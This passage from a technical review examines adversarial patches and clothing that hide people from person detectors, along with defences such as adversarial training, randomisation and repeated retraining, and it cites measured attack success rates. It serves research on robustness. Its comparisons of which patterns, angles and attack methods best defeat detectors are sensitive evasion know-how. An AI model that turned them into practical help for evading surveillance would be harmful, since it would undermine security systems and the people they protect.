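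The formula also shows why the number of values matters. If the patch had 270,000 values, each with a weight of only 1/90,000, an optimised patch could lower the score by 3, just enough to hide the person. A patch of random −1s and 1s would typically change the score by about 0.006, because most of its effects cancel out. Real detectors are not linear, but the calculation suggests how an optimised pattern can hide a person when a noise square of the same size has almost no effect.

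The weights in the second row were chosen by hand, but training can produce something similar. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier that trains only on the latest worst-case perturbation. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, and the attack moves the two averages to −0.2 and 0.2. Because the averages have swapped signs, retraining on the attacked data makes the weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker reverses the shift. The robust solution gives such features zero weight.

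This proof assumes that every training example carries the latest perturbation. Person-detector training also includes people without patches, which should limit such reversals. The theorem therefore shows one way retraining can fail, but not that YOLOv2 or YOLOv10 failed this way.

### Who moves last

Either player gains by moving last. Suppose the defender owns only the first two detectors in the toy example. If the attacker has to show the patch first, the defender can always pick a detector that finds the person, because no patch brings both scores down to 0. If the defender has to pick first, the attacker always wins. In general,

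$$\max_{\delta\in S}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\delta),$$

where $L(\theta,\delta)$ is the detector's average loss with patch $\delta$. On the left the defender answers a known patch, and on the right the attacker answers known weights.

Retraining on a fixed collection of patches lets the defender adjust the detector's weights to patches that already exist. Once the detector is in use, an attacker can design a new patch against those weights. A low training loss therefore reflects performance on an easier problem than the one the defender faces in use. The defender can retrain after seeing the new patch, but the attacker can then respond again, and whether this cycle ever settles is a separate question.

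In the toy example, the defender could also run both detectors and report a person whenever either one does. This works because no patch in the example fools both. With real detectors, a single patch may well do so, since an attacker can optimise it against both.

### Why approximate worst cases are not enough

Generating patches during training gives the defender a better approximation of the attacker's reply. It remains an approximation, because the program stops after a few steps and keeps the best patch it has found. If $\hat L(\theta)$ is the loss with that patch and $L(\theta)$ the loss with the worst patch that exists, then

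$$\hat L(\theta)\le L(\theta).$$

Training can lower $\hat L$ by making the detector more robust, which lowers $L$ too, or by making the search worse at finding the patches that still work. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that optimisation may favour the second outcome, because $\hat L$ understates $L$ when the search fails. In the toy example, the score with the training patch rose from −1 to 2.5, while the true lowest score fell from −1 to −2.5.

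Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference $L-\hat L$ the model's obscurity to an attack. They measured how large it can be for image classifiers under faint perturbations of the whole image. Their stronger search estimates gradients from the model's outputs, as query attacks do. It reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up the image first, from 75% to below 10%, and reduced another defence's accuracy from 75% to 0. The accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier barely fell from 47%.

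This result shows, for one classifier and one kind of attack, that training against approximate worst cases can produce real robustness, but it doesn't give the defender an upper limit on the loss.

Computing the worst case exactly would provide that limit, but it is impractical. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, exact methods could take hours for a single input even on small networks with a few hundred hidden units. Training would need one of these calculations at every step.

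### Keeping the weights secret

Even if real attackers rarely have the detector's weights, the patches that fool it still exist. Keeping the weights secret only makes those patches harder to find, so the value of secrecy depends on how well an attacker can search without the weights.

One way to attack a detector whose model is secret is to train a patch on a substitute model and transfer it. Li and colleagues' results for the three PBCAT detectors, under the 2019 type of patch, show how much secrecy protected them. The table gives AP for people on INRIA at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

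| Attacked detector | Its own patch | Patches made for the other two | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.6% | 80.7% and 83.1% | 3 to 6 points |
| FCOS | 58.0% | 80.0% and 79.3% | 21 to 22 points |
| DN-DETR | 56.3% | 69.2% and 59.9% | 4 to 13 points |

Secrecy helped FCOS a great deal but did little for Faster R-CNN, which was already the most robust of the three. The substitutes were trained with the same method and data as their targets, so an attacker with an ordinary public model might do less well. But newer attacks are designed for this situation. The attack by Yan and colleagues lowers the confidence scores, shifts the boxes and disturbs non-maximum suppression at the same time, so that one stage of the detector cannot make up for damage to another.

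An attacker who can query the detector doesn't need a substitute. In the toy example, five queries reveal everything. One sets all four values to 0, and each of the others sets a single value to 1 and the rest to 0. Larger patches require a less direct search, but the number of queries is still modest. The query attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5 and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. An attack counted as successful if the confidence for the image's top class fell by at least 0.25, to no more than 0.10. For YOLOv5, the paper's results table gives a median of 1,079 queries, though the text also mentions 49.

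The reported 89.7% for Faster R-CNN is harder to interpret, because the table lists a typical fall in confidence of only 0.075, which doesn't fit the criterion for success. All three detectors were undefended, and the patches were not universal. The same paper cites an earlier attack that needed about 110,000 queries to find a universal patch. That patch reduced the AP of a small YOLOv3 model to 23%.

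Secrecy therefore helps most when the attacker cannot query the detector or guess what it resembles. A camera that triggers an alarm only in a guarded control room is closer to that situation than a detector sold as a product, which an attacker can buy and test.

### Printing, angle and distance

A patch must still work after it is printed and photographed, which limits the patterns an attacker can use. The effect of distance is the easiest to measure. If a person is 120 pixels wide in the image and the patch is half as wide, the 300-by-300-pixel pattern shrinks to 60 by 60 pixels, or 10,800 color values. At three times the distance, it has 1,200 values, less than half a percent of the original 270,000.

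Bagley and colleagues explain that rescaling mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away fine patterns. In the toy example, a camera too far away to separate the four values would record their average, which is 0 for the new patch (−1, −1, 1, 1), and the score would return to 3. A pattern made of larger areas would remain visible, however. An attacker can search for such patterns directly, as Bagley and colleagues do by grouping pixels into blocks of uniform colour during the optimisation. They note that fewer and larger areas make the pattern more durable but leave the attacker fewer ways to fool the detector.

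These limits narrow the attacker's options more than secrecy does, because they rule out some patches instead of just making them harder to find. They also help the defender, who can concentrate training on patterns that a camera could record. But the limits are loosest at close range, where the printed patches of Zheng and colleagues were most effective. An attacker who can choose when and where to appear may be able to avoid the distances at which the patch fails.

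### Larger models and stronger training attacks

A larger model might learn to handle more patches at once. Li and colleagues suspect that limited capacity is one reason training with very large patches went badly. There is little direct evidence for person detectors. In Gittings and colleagues' generator experiment, a larger backbone came with much better protection in Mask R-CNN but hardly any in Faster R-CNN. A larger model can also use its extra capacity to memorise the training patches. For image classifiers, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* emphasises the amount of training data, because robustness often fails to generalise to new images. A larger detector trained on the same few patches could likewise fail against new ones.

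The evidence is better for using stronger attacks during training. In experiments on image classifiers, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied the number of inner steps used to find each perturbation. Accuracy under attack rose by 2.59 points from 4 steps to 8, by another 0.75 from 8 to 10, and by another 0.51 from 10 to 16. The total gain was 3.85 points for about 3.4 times the computation, if each inner step takes as much as a weight update.

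These classifiers faced faint perturbations, for which four steps may already make a reasonably strong attack. Patches probably need more, so extra steps might help a person detector more before the returns diminish. Stronger training attacks also make it harder for a detector to score well just by blocking the attack's search for a patch. Of the four objections, this one proposes the change that most reduces the attack surface itself.

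### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on clean images, so a defender cannot always keep adding stronger patches to the training. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports this drop for the earlier adversarial training schemes for object detectors that it reviews. When Li and colleagues reproduced one of these schemes, MTD, its AP on clean INRIA images was 92.3%, compared with 96.2% for ordinary training. PBCAT lost only 0.8 points, and the YOLOv10 models of Bayer and colleagues lost at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

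The toy example suggests how adversarial training could make a detector miss people who have no patch. The robust detector succeeds by responding less to the part of the body where the patch sits. Suppose someone is behind a counter, and their hidden legs and turned head lower the starting score from 3 to −1.5. Their ordinary shirt has the values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The original detector gives this person a score of 0.5 and finds them, but the robust one gives −0.5 and misses them.

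Theoretical work describes a more general version of this conflict. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict for some kinds of data, and Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to features that help on clean images but change easily under attack. Balcan and colleagues use data of this kind, with one reliable feature and many weak ones.

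Suppose one reliable feature gives the right class 95% of the time, and 400 independent weak features each average 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.4 can swap the two classes' averages, and accuracy then falls to almost zero. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. No single fixed classifier of this simple kind can reach both 99.9% on clean data and 95% under attack.

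Researchers dispute whether images are like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart. Roughly, this classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest example, so an attacker who can move an input less than half the distance between the classes cannot change the answer. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the classes overlap in the data with one reliable feature. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a drop in clean accuracy as usual in adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work suggesting the drop may not be inevitable.

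For a patch that covers a tenth of a person, both goals are probably compatible in principle. A human viewer can easily see the person behind the cardboard square, so the head, arms and legs must contain enough information. This is less clear for someone far away or mostly hidden, because the patch may cover the only visible part. Even if a good detector exists, training may not find it. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether robustness to physical attacks has an inherent cost.

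Researchers have found ways to reduce the accuracy that image classifiers lose on clean images when they are trained adversarially. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* lists several, including TRADES, a training objective that explicitly balances accuracy on clean images against robustness to attacks, and the use of extra unlabelled images. RobustDet, an object detector, changes its weights depending on whether the image looks attacked. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, it did better than earlier training schemes on both clean and attacked images, but its AP averaged over classes was still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

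PBCAT and the retrained YOLOv10 models lost little clean accuracy, which is therefore encouraging but incomplete evidence. Some patches still fool both kinds of detector, and nobody has measured how much clean accuracy the detectors would lose if they were made to resist every patch.

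## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

A defender who discovers a new patch can retrain the detector with it, and the attacker can then optimise another patch against the retrained detector. Ji and colleagues ran three such rounds with YOLOv2, mainly to collect varied patches. Bayer and colleagues ran five with YOLOv10 to study the cycle itself.

Models and patches are numbered by their place in the sequence. The ordinary detector is model 0. Attacking it produces first-order patches, and retraining with those produces model 1. Attacking model 1 produces second-order patches, and retraining with those produces model 2. In general, an attack on model $n$ produces patches of order $n+1$. For model 2, third-order patches are new, and first- and second-order patches are old. A higher-order patch was made later in the sequence but isn't necessarily stronger.

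### Five rounds against YOLOv10

Bayer and colleagues optimised either one or three training patches per round, and trained each model either on the latest patches alone or on those from all rounds so far. This gave four series of models. By the fifth round, training drew on a pool of 1, 3, 5 or 15 patches, depending on the series.

They tested every model with the four held-out patches of each order on COCO validation images, with a patch at the centre of about half of the people. The main measure is the further loss,

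$$\Delta AP = AP_{\text{grey}} - AP_{\text{patch}},$$

which is how much lower AP is with adversarial patches than with grey squares of the same size. All AP figures are for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

In the two series with one new patch per round, clean AP stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 through all five rounds, and AP with grey squares stayed at about 0.52 to 0.54. In the simplest series, which used no patches from earlier rounds, adversarial patches lowered AP below the grey-square level by a mean of 0.10 across all combinations of models and patches. The largest drop was 0.16, from about 0.52 to about 0.36. Only half of the people carried a patch, so the detector must have done considerably worse on those who did.

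All the retrained models in this series did better than the ordinary detector against first-order patches. Higher-order patches did much more damage than first-order ones on average. But that average covers mostly retrained models, which had some protection against first-order patches, so it doesn't show whether the higher-order patches were stronger or just unfamiliar to the models.

Bayer and colleagues also tested their patches on 21 detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families, none of which had been adversarially trained. When the patches came from rounds in which the retrained models had seen only the latest patches, second-order patches harmed the 21 detectors significantly more than first-order ones. After that, the patches tended to become weaker, slightly in the series with one patch per round and strongly in the series with three. When the retrained models had also seen all earlier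 patches, later patches tended to do more damage, although the trend fluctuated between rounds.

An attacker can therefore use a retrained detector to make better patches against undefended detectors. Bayer and colleagues suggest that a patch transfers better when the model it was made for still resembles an ordinary detector internally. This might explain why some later patches transferred poorly, but it doesn't explain why second-order patches worked better than first-order ones.

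The best results under attack came from the series that added three new patches per round and kept all the earlier ones. Either its detectors were more robust or its patches were weaker. Bayer and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their reasoning is hard to follow because the paper, as worded, reports a lower AP on the 21 detectors for several orders of patch from this series, which would mean that those patches were stronger.

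In every series, later models did better on average across all orders of patch than earlier ones. But against patches newer than those they were trained on, they recovered only part of the AP they had with grey squares. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against these patches.

They also advise caution about the results, because the datasets and patch sizes differed between attack and training, and because a different learning rate, optimiser or number of epochs might have produced stronger patches. They attacked only the class "person", while the detectors learned all 80 COCO classes.

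It is still unknown whether the process converges. In the series with three patches per round, each order needed seven patches, including those for testing, and optimising all seven took about 25 hours. Bayer and colleagues think many more rounds would be feasible only with smaller patches, which have fewer pixels to optimise. If longer runs showed that the patches keep returning to a few types, defenders could train on those types directly.

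### Losing protection against earlier patches

In the series that used three patches per round and no earlier ones, each retraining lost some of the protection that the previous one had added. Model 1 did better against first-order patches than model 2 did, model 2 did better against second-order patches than model 3 did, and the same pattern held for the next two orders. This loss did not occur in either series that kept the old patches.

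The toy detector with four patch values shows how this can happen. Retraining on its first patch, (−1, −1, −1, −1), exposed it to a second, (−1, −1, 1, 1). If the defender now trains only on the second patch, the original weights work, with a score of 3. The attacker can then return to the first patch, and the cycle can repeat forever. A defender who trains on both patches has to find weights that work against both, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

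The paper doesn't say whether each YOLOv10 model started from the weights of the one before. If every retraining started afresh, model 2 was never trained on first-order patches, and its protection against them came entirely from similarities between the two orders. If training continued from the old weights, the model lost some of what it had learned.

Forgetting of this kind is well documented in image classifiers. In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) trained classifiers in succession on PGD and FGSM, a weaker attack that takes only one step. Both attacks make faint changes to the whole image. On CIFAR10, a classifier trained on PGD and then FGSM was right on 17.1% of images under PGD, compared with 42.6% for one trained on both together. In the opposite order, accuracy under FGSM was 34.9%, compared with 49.8% for joint training. The loss was greater when the weaker attack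 came second. A detector could likewise lose robustness to earlier patches if one round's search found only a weak patch and the defender trained on that patch alone.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, also found that tuning a classifier on a new attack weakens its protection against previous ones. To reduce this effect, they add a penalty to the training loss based on the distance between the classifier's outputs on a clean image and on the attacked version. They prove that, apart from a small sampling error, the gap in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move these outputs, so a classifier whose outputs barely move under either attack performs similarly under both. The penalty raised accuracy by 5.48 points when each image was scored on the most harmful of three kinds of attack.

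For patches, a simpler remedy is to keep the old ones. Zhou and Hua designed their method for defenders who no longer have the old attack data, for instance for privacy or legal reasons. A 256 by 256 pixel patch is a small file, and the program can paste it onto the training images again at any time.

If training keeps every patch, each one appears less often as the collection grows. If a quarter of the people in the training images carry a patch and the program chooses evenly among 15 patches, each patch appears on about 1.7% of people. With 150 patches, each appears on about 0.17%, and the detector may learn too little about the newest one.

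The classifier studies suggest two ways to manage a large collection of attacks. One method that Dai and colleagues tested chooses attacks in proportion to the errors they currently cause. If three patches hide 10%, 10% and 30% of people, the program would use the third for 60% of the patched images. An old patch that became effective again would automatically return to regular use. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) sorts old examples by how uncertain the classifier is about them and keeps a fixed number, taken at regular intervals from the sorted list, so that both easy and difficult ones remain. None of the published studies covered here tests either method on person detectors with patches, but both would fit into the training program described earlier.

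### What each side pays for a round

In Bayer and colleagues' study, a new patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on one graphics card. The defender has to optimise patches too, both for training and for testing, and then train the detector for 100 epochs on COCO. Bayer and colleagues don't report how long that training took. In Ji and colleagues' study, retraining took 16 days of graphics-card time, compared with one day for a patch. An attacker could therefore have run the search 16 times with the computing time of one retraining and kept the best result.

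Faster retraining could narrow this gap. Dai and colleagues trained their classifiers for 100 epochs at first but for only 10 when a new attack appeared. A similar reduction would bring Ji and colleagues' retraining down to 1.6 card-days, but it is uncertain whether so little training would be enough for a person detector.

The defender also has to validate the new model before using it, while the attacker has to print another patch. Even the modest test plan described earlier takes more than six days on one card. The operator would then need to check for new false alarms on footage from its own cameras and install the model on every device. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Bayer and colleagues measured how much work these steps take, which probably depends more on the organisation than on the detector.

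These comparisons assume that the attacker has the weights of every new model. If the defender keeps them secret, the attacker must steal them again after each update, query the new detector or rely on a patch made for another model. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) show in *Randomization matters* that, in their theoretical model of attacks on classifiers, an attack designed to work against any unknown classifier is always weaker than the best attack on a known one. They don't say by how much. For person detectors, the measured benefit of secrecy ranged from 3 to 22 points of AP.

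Failed attempts also help the defender if someone notices them. An attacker who tests patches in front of a guarded camera may be caught on the first failure and leave the defender a picture of the patch to train on. Testing on a private copy of the detector carries no such risk, even over thousands of failures.

A successful attempt is harder to notice because the detector reports nothing. Under Dai and colleagues' definition of success over time, the defender may have a higher loss for a limited period after discovering a new attack but must then return to a lower one. A patch that hides people for a year before anyone finds out therefore counts as new on the day of discovery, so an operator should also look for missed people by other means, such as having staff review samples of footage.

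In both person-detector studies, a single team simulated every round, acting as both attacker and defender. The simulated attacker got the new weights immediately after each retraining and attacked again with the same method. A real attacker might wait months, change methods or give up. The experiments show what can happen when both sides keep responding, but not how often an operator would have to retrain or whether such a cycle has occurred with a deployed detector.

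### Whether the cycle can settle

Game theory describes a possible end to the cycle as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing alone. With $L(\theta,\delta)$ again the average loss of a detector with weights $\theta$ against patch $\delta$, a fixed detector $\theta^{*}$ and a fixed patch $\delta^{*}$ are in equilibrium if

$$L(\theta^{*},\delta)\;\le\;L(\theta^{*},\delta^{*})\;\le\;L(\theta,\delta^{*})$$

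for every other patch $\delta$ and all other weights $\theta$. The first inequality means that no patch does more harm to this detector, and the second that no detector does better against this patch.

Pinot and colleagues prove that no such equilibrium exists in their model. In a simple example, class A points lie to the left of 0 on a line, class B points lie to the right, and the attacker can move each point by up to 0.5. The attacker moves every point within 0.5 of 0 to the other side and leaves the rest alone, because moving them would take effort without causing an error. The strip just to the right of 0 now contains only class A points, and the strip just to the left only class B points, so the defender's best reply is to swap the labels of the two strips. The old attack then moves points to where the classifier labels them correctly, so the attacker has to change it.

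The proof assumes two classes and lets the defender use the sign of any continuous function as a classifier. The attacker can choose a different small change for each input. Most importantly, the proof penalizes the attacker either for how many inputs it changes or for how far it moves them. Pinot and colleagues show that without this penalty an equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the defender can do nothing to counter it.

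The assumption that attackers face a penalty is realistic for patches, since carrying one may attract attention. The other assumptions fit less well, because a universal patch uses one pattern for all images and makes large changes to a small area. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that attacks on person detectors go on forever. It also doesn't establish how harmful each new attack is, so the best attack could keep changing while the damage became small.

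Balcan and colleagues found an equilibrium in a different model, where the classifier is linear and attacking carries no penalty. The equilibrium classifier is the robust one, which gives no weight to features that the attacker can reverse. In the earlier example, where a feature averaged 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, the equilibrium attack shifts each average by only 0.3, although it could shift it by 0.5. Both averages become 0, so the feature no longer helps tell the classes apart, and the defender has no reason to give it positive or negative weight.

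But alternating between attack and retraining may never lead there. An attacker who always uses the full 0.5 causes the reversals described earlier, and Balcan and colleagues prove that these can continue indefinitely when the data contain enough such features. In an experiment with artificial data, a classifier trained in alternating rounds got every clean example right but every attacked example wrong. Another, trained directly on the formula for the worst case, got 70% of each right.

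They also varied the number of weight updates per turn, using a linear classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. With one update, training by turns was about as robust as training on the formula. With two, accuracy under attack was about 10 points lower, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. The classifier did worse the more completely it adapted to the latest attack. If this carried over to person detectors, adjusting patches and weights in small alternating steps would be better than fully retraining on the latest patch. Person detectors are very different from linear classifiers, so it may not carry over, but the YOLOv10 results are also evidence against training on the latest patches alone.

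### Choosing a detector at random

An equilibrium may exist if both sides can choose at random. For example, each of the first two toy detectors has a patch that fools it, but no patch fools both. If the defender flips a coin between the detectors for each image, no patch hides the person more than half of the time. An attacker who flips a coin between the two patches succeeds half of the time whichever detector the defender uses, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

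*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that a classifier and an attacker who both randomise always have at least an approximate equilibrium, where neither can gain more than a chosen small amount by changing strategy. The proof assumes a loss with an upper limit, mild continuity conditions, and an attacker who can move each input only a limited distance. The equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be good for the defender. In the paper's small example, randomising lowers the error rate under attack only from 100% to 75%.

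Randomising can make sense for the defender even when the attacker's gain does not equal the defender's loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models the two sides with different objectives and finds that, at equilibrium, the defender chooses the detection threshold at random.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out when a random mixture helps. Its error rate under attack is

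$$R_{\text{mix}}=\bar R-\bar\pi.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average error rate of the individual classifiers, each facing the best attack on itself. For a single image, the gap $\pi$ is the share of the mixture that the attacker can fool using a separate attack on each classifier, minus the largest share that one attack can fool at once. Its average over all images is $\bar\pi$. In the toy example, the attacker can fool either detector separately but only half of the mixture at once, so the error rate is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. If the same patch fooled both detectors, the gap would be 0 and choosing between them with a coin flip would not reduce the error rate. Two detectors retrained on similar patches may well share weaknesses, so a defender should measure the gap before relying on it.

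They also prove that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well. If the randomised classifier chooses at random among several classifiers, the fixed one can be a weighted vote of those same classifiers. In the toy example, running both detectors works better than choosing one by coin flip. A defender therefore gains from randomness only when the available fixed classifiers are too limited, which helps to reconcile the theorems. With more than two classes, randomness can matter more, according to Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

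Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two image classifiers. They trained the first adversarially and the second on images made to fool the first, then used the second for a random 20% of decisions. On CIFAR10, the mixture was 55% accurate under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained classifier alone. On clean images, the mixture was 80% accurate and the adversarially trained classifier 83%. The improvement under attack is uncertain, because Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found the existing ways of building such mixtures more vulnerable than first claimed.

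Randomness can also help an attacker who can try again. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who needs only one mistake from a classifier and can resubmit the same image easily and without risk. If a randomized classifier is right 90% of the time on that image, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Resubmitting the image to a fixed classifier doesn't help the attacker, because the answer is the same every time.

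For a person walking past a camera, the advantage is reversed. The person needs the detector to miss them in every frame, while the defender may need only one detection. If the defender flips a coin to choose between two detectors for each frame, a patch that fools only one of them has a $0.5^{10}$ chance, about 0.1%, of hiding someone for ten frames. If the defender flips only once for the whole day, the chance is 50%. The defender can get the same benefit without randomness by alternating between the detectors, or by running both on every frame if the hardware allows it and the extra false alarms are acceptable.

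## Larger patches, printed clothing and natural-looking patterns

In the simulated rounds, the attacker responded to each retraining with another, similar square patch. A real attacker can also use a larger patch, a garment that shows the pattern from every side, or a picture that looks like an ordinary print. The training images may contain nothing similar, so the defender relies on the detector to generalise from squares to these forms.

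### Larger patches

Zhang and colleagues measured how patch size affects a defence called feature norm clipping (FNC). A detector represents each region of an image as a list of numbers, or feature vector, and adversarial patches tend to produce vectors of unusually large magnitude. FNC limits this magnitude. It does not depend on an assumption about patch size, so there is no obvious reason for it to fail on larger patches.

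They ran the 2019 attack on Faster R-CNN with INRIA images and varied the patch's width from 0.2 to 0.3 of the diagonal of the person's box. For a box 120 pixels wide and 300 high, the patch grows from 65 to 97 pixels wide and from 12% to 26% of the box's area. The pattern had 300 by 300 pixels at every size, so the optimiser had the same number of values to adjust. But a larger patch keeps more of its detail when the program shrinks the pattern to fit the person, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of area.

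At the smallest patch size, the detector with FNC had an AP of at least 53% (overlap threshold 0.5) with every type of patch, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. As the patches grew, its AP fell quickly with patches made for the defended detector. Tests using only patches made for the undefended detector would have missed this, because AP with those stayed above 60%. At one and a half times the original width, FNC no longer gave any significant benefit against patches made for the defended detector.

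An adversarially trained detector can have the same weakness as FNC, which filters features and involves no adversarial training. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reports new white-box attacks on a Faster R-CNN trained on faint perturbations of the whole image. Training raised AP with the 2019 patch from 37.0% to 55.5%. With a larger patch, designed for a T-shirt, it raised AP only from 8.9% to 9.6%. The T-shirt attack also simulates folds in the fabric, so patch size may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

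YOLOv8 seems to be an exception, since the trained version had a higher AP with the T-shirt patch (43.5%) than with the smaller one (38.3%). But the attack on the trained detector alone had probably not found the most effective T-shirt patch. When the researchers added SAC, a program that finds and removes patches, a new T-shirt patch reduced AP to 22.2%, and an extra defence should not make the attacker's task easier.

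Zheng and colleagues found that defences that erase the patch also protect people less well against larger patches, even though they locate them more accurately. This is probably because less of the person remains once the patch is gone. When Li and colleagues trained their detector on larger patches, the largest ones made it less robust.

### Clothing that covers the body

A board wider than the person holding it would attract attention. Patterned clothing covers more of the person and looks less odd. It also leaves the head, hands and outline visible, so the detector loses little information about where the person is. Almost all of the harm comes from the optimised pattern. On a computer-rendered figure, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% when the clothes had a random texture and 0.03% when the texture was optimised.

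Zhang and colleagues optimised this texture on the rendered figure, in front of 376 photographed backgrounds, and tested it on another 130. They put no limits on its colours or motifs beyond a preference for smoothness. Their nine defences were adversarial training, FNC and seven others, most of which filter the image before it reaches the detector. Clothing made for the undefended Faster R-CNN reduced AP to 5.3% or less with each of those seven. Adversarial training and FNC resisted it better, so the researchers optimised new textures against each of them, which reduced AP to 6.0% and 0.9%, respectively. On FCOS, AP was no higher than 6.7% with any defence.

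The adversarially trained model in these tests was trained only on faint perturbations of the whole image, limited to the same strength as in PBCAT, and never on patches. This training improved detection of people in unusual clothing in general. On random textures, FCOS had an AP of 91.6% with it and 63.7% without it. But it gave little protection against a texture optimised for the trained model.

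For the physical test, the researchers printed four textures and had each made into a shirt and trousers. They optimised one against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against the FNC version, one against the adversarially trained version, and the fourth against all three together. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful in a frame if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the true box by more than 0.5.

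| Clothing made against | AP of trained model, rendered | Attack success on undefended model, filmed | Attack success on trained model, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 62.7% | 96.1% | 5.47% |
| FNC version | 69.1% | 78.1% | 7.81% |
| Adversarially trained model | 6.0% | 68.0% | 76.56% |
| All three together | 11.1% | 96.1% | 64.84% |

Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate of clothing made for the undefended model from 96.1% to 5.47%, but clothing made for the trained model reached 76.56%. Testing only the first set would therefore make adversarial training look like a nearly complete solution. Both sets cover the same parts of the body and come from the same optimisation program. The main difference is the model the program attacked, so the change from patches to clothing does not explain the gap.

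The fourth set is probably the most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running. It worked almost as well on the trained model, and just as well on the undefended model, as clothing made for each model alone. Against the seven defences not used in its optimisation, it succeeded in 69.5% to 96.1% of frames. But those defences all protected the ordinary Faster R-CNN, one of the three targets, so the result doesn't show that the clothing would work on an unknown detector.

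The success rates for all four sets were the same with SAC or NAPGuard, another defence that looks for patches, as with no defence, most likely because neither defence recognised the clothing as a patch.

*Spectral Decomposition*, a later paper by the same group, used videos of people in clothes made to attack the undefended Faster R-CNN, with 192 frames for each of two attacks. The adversarially trained version had an AP of 99% on one and 100% on the other. These results are good evidence that adversarial training protects against someone who reuses a published pattern, but little evidence that it protects against a new one.

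### How far the filmed results reach

The filmed test was small. All the published success rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per set of clothes. If so, the trained model missed the wearer in 7 frames with clothing designed to fool the undefended model, in 98 with clothing designed to fool the trained model, and in 83 with the shared set. Chance can't plausibly explain the jump from 7 to 98. The difference between 98 and 83 is less certain, because neighbouring frames of a video are very similar. Both wearers were young adults between 178 and 188 cm tall, so the test doesn't show how well the clothes work on people of other builds.

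The filmed test apparently included no ordinary clothes, so it doesn't show how often each detector misses people anyway. The trained model missed people wearing clothing made for another model in only 7 frames (5.47%), which gives a rough idea of its ordinary miss rate. Ordinary misses can therefore account for only a small part of the 76.56%.

Averaging over a full turn also hides the worst case. From the front, at 4 metres, the shared set succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible. For a camera facing a corridor or an entrance, the success rate from the front is therefore more relevant than the average.

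Averaged over all angles, the attack succeeded less often at greater distances from the camera, except against Jedi, a filter that looks for unusually irregular regions, and the adversarially trained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trained model is worse at detecting small figures. If so, some of its failures at long range are ordinary misses. Filming the same people in plain clothes would reveal them. The attack's success rate stayed above 20% against all nine defences at every distance tested.

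Results on rendered images did not reliably predict results on film. On rendered images, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences against the shared set, at 17.2%, but it ranked fifth on film, where the attack succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

### The cost of looking natural

The attacker in these tests could use any pattern. Two earlier attacks restrict the pattern, which must repeat across the fabric in AdvTexture and look like camouflage in AdvCaT. The table compares AP for Faster R-CNN (overlap threshold 0.5) on the rendered figure, with a new texture for each model.

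| Texture | Undefended | Trained on faint perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the pattern | 0.03% | 6.0% |
| AdvTexture | 0.2% | 29.1% |
| AdvCaT | 0.3% | 39.6% |

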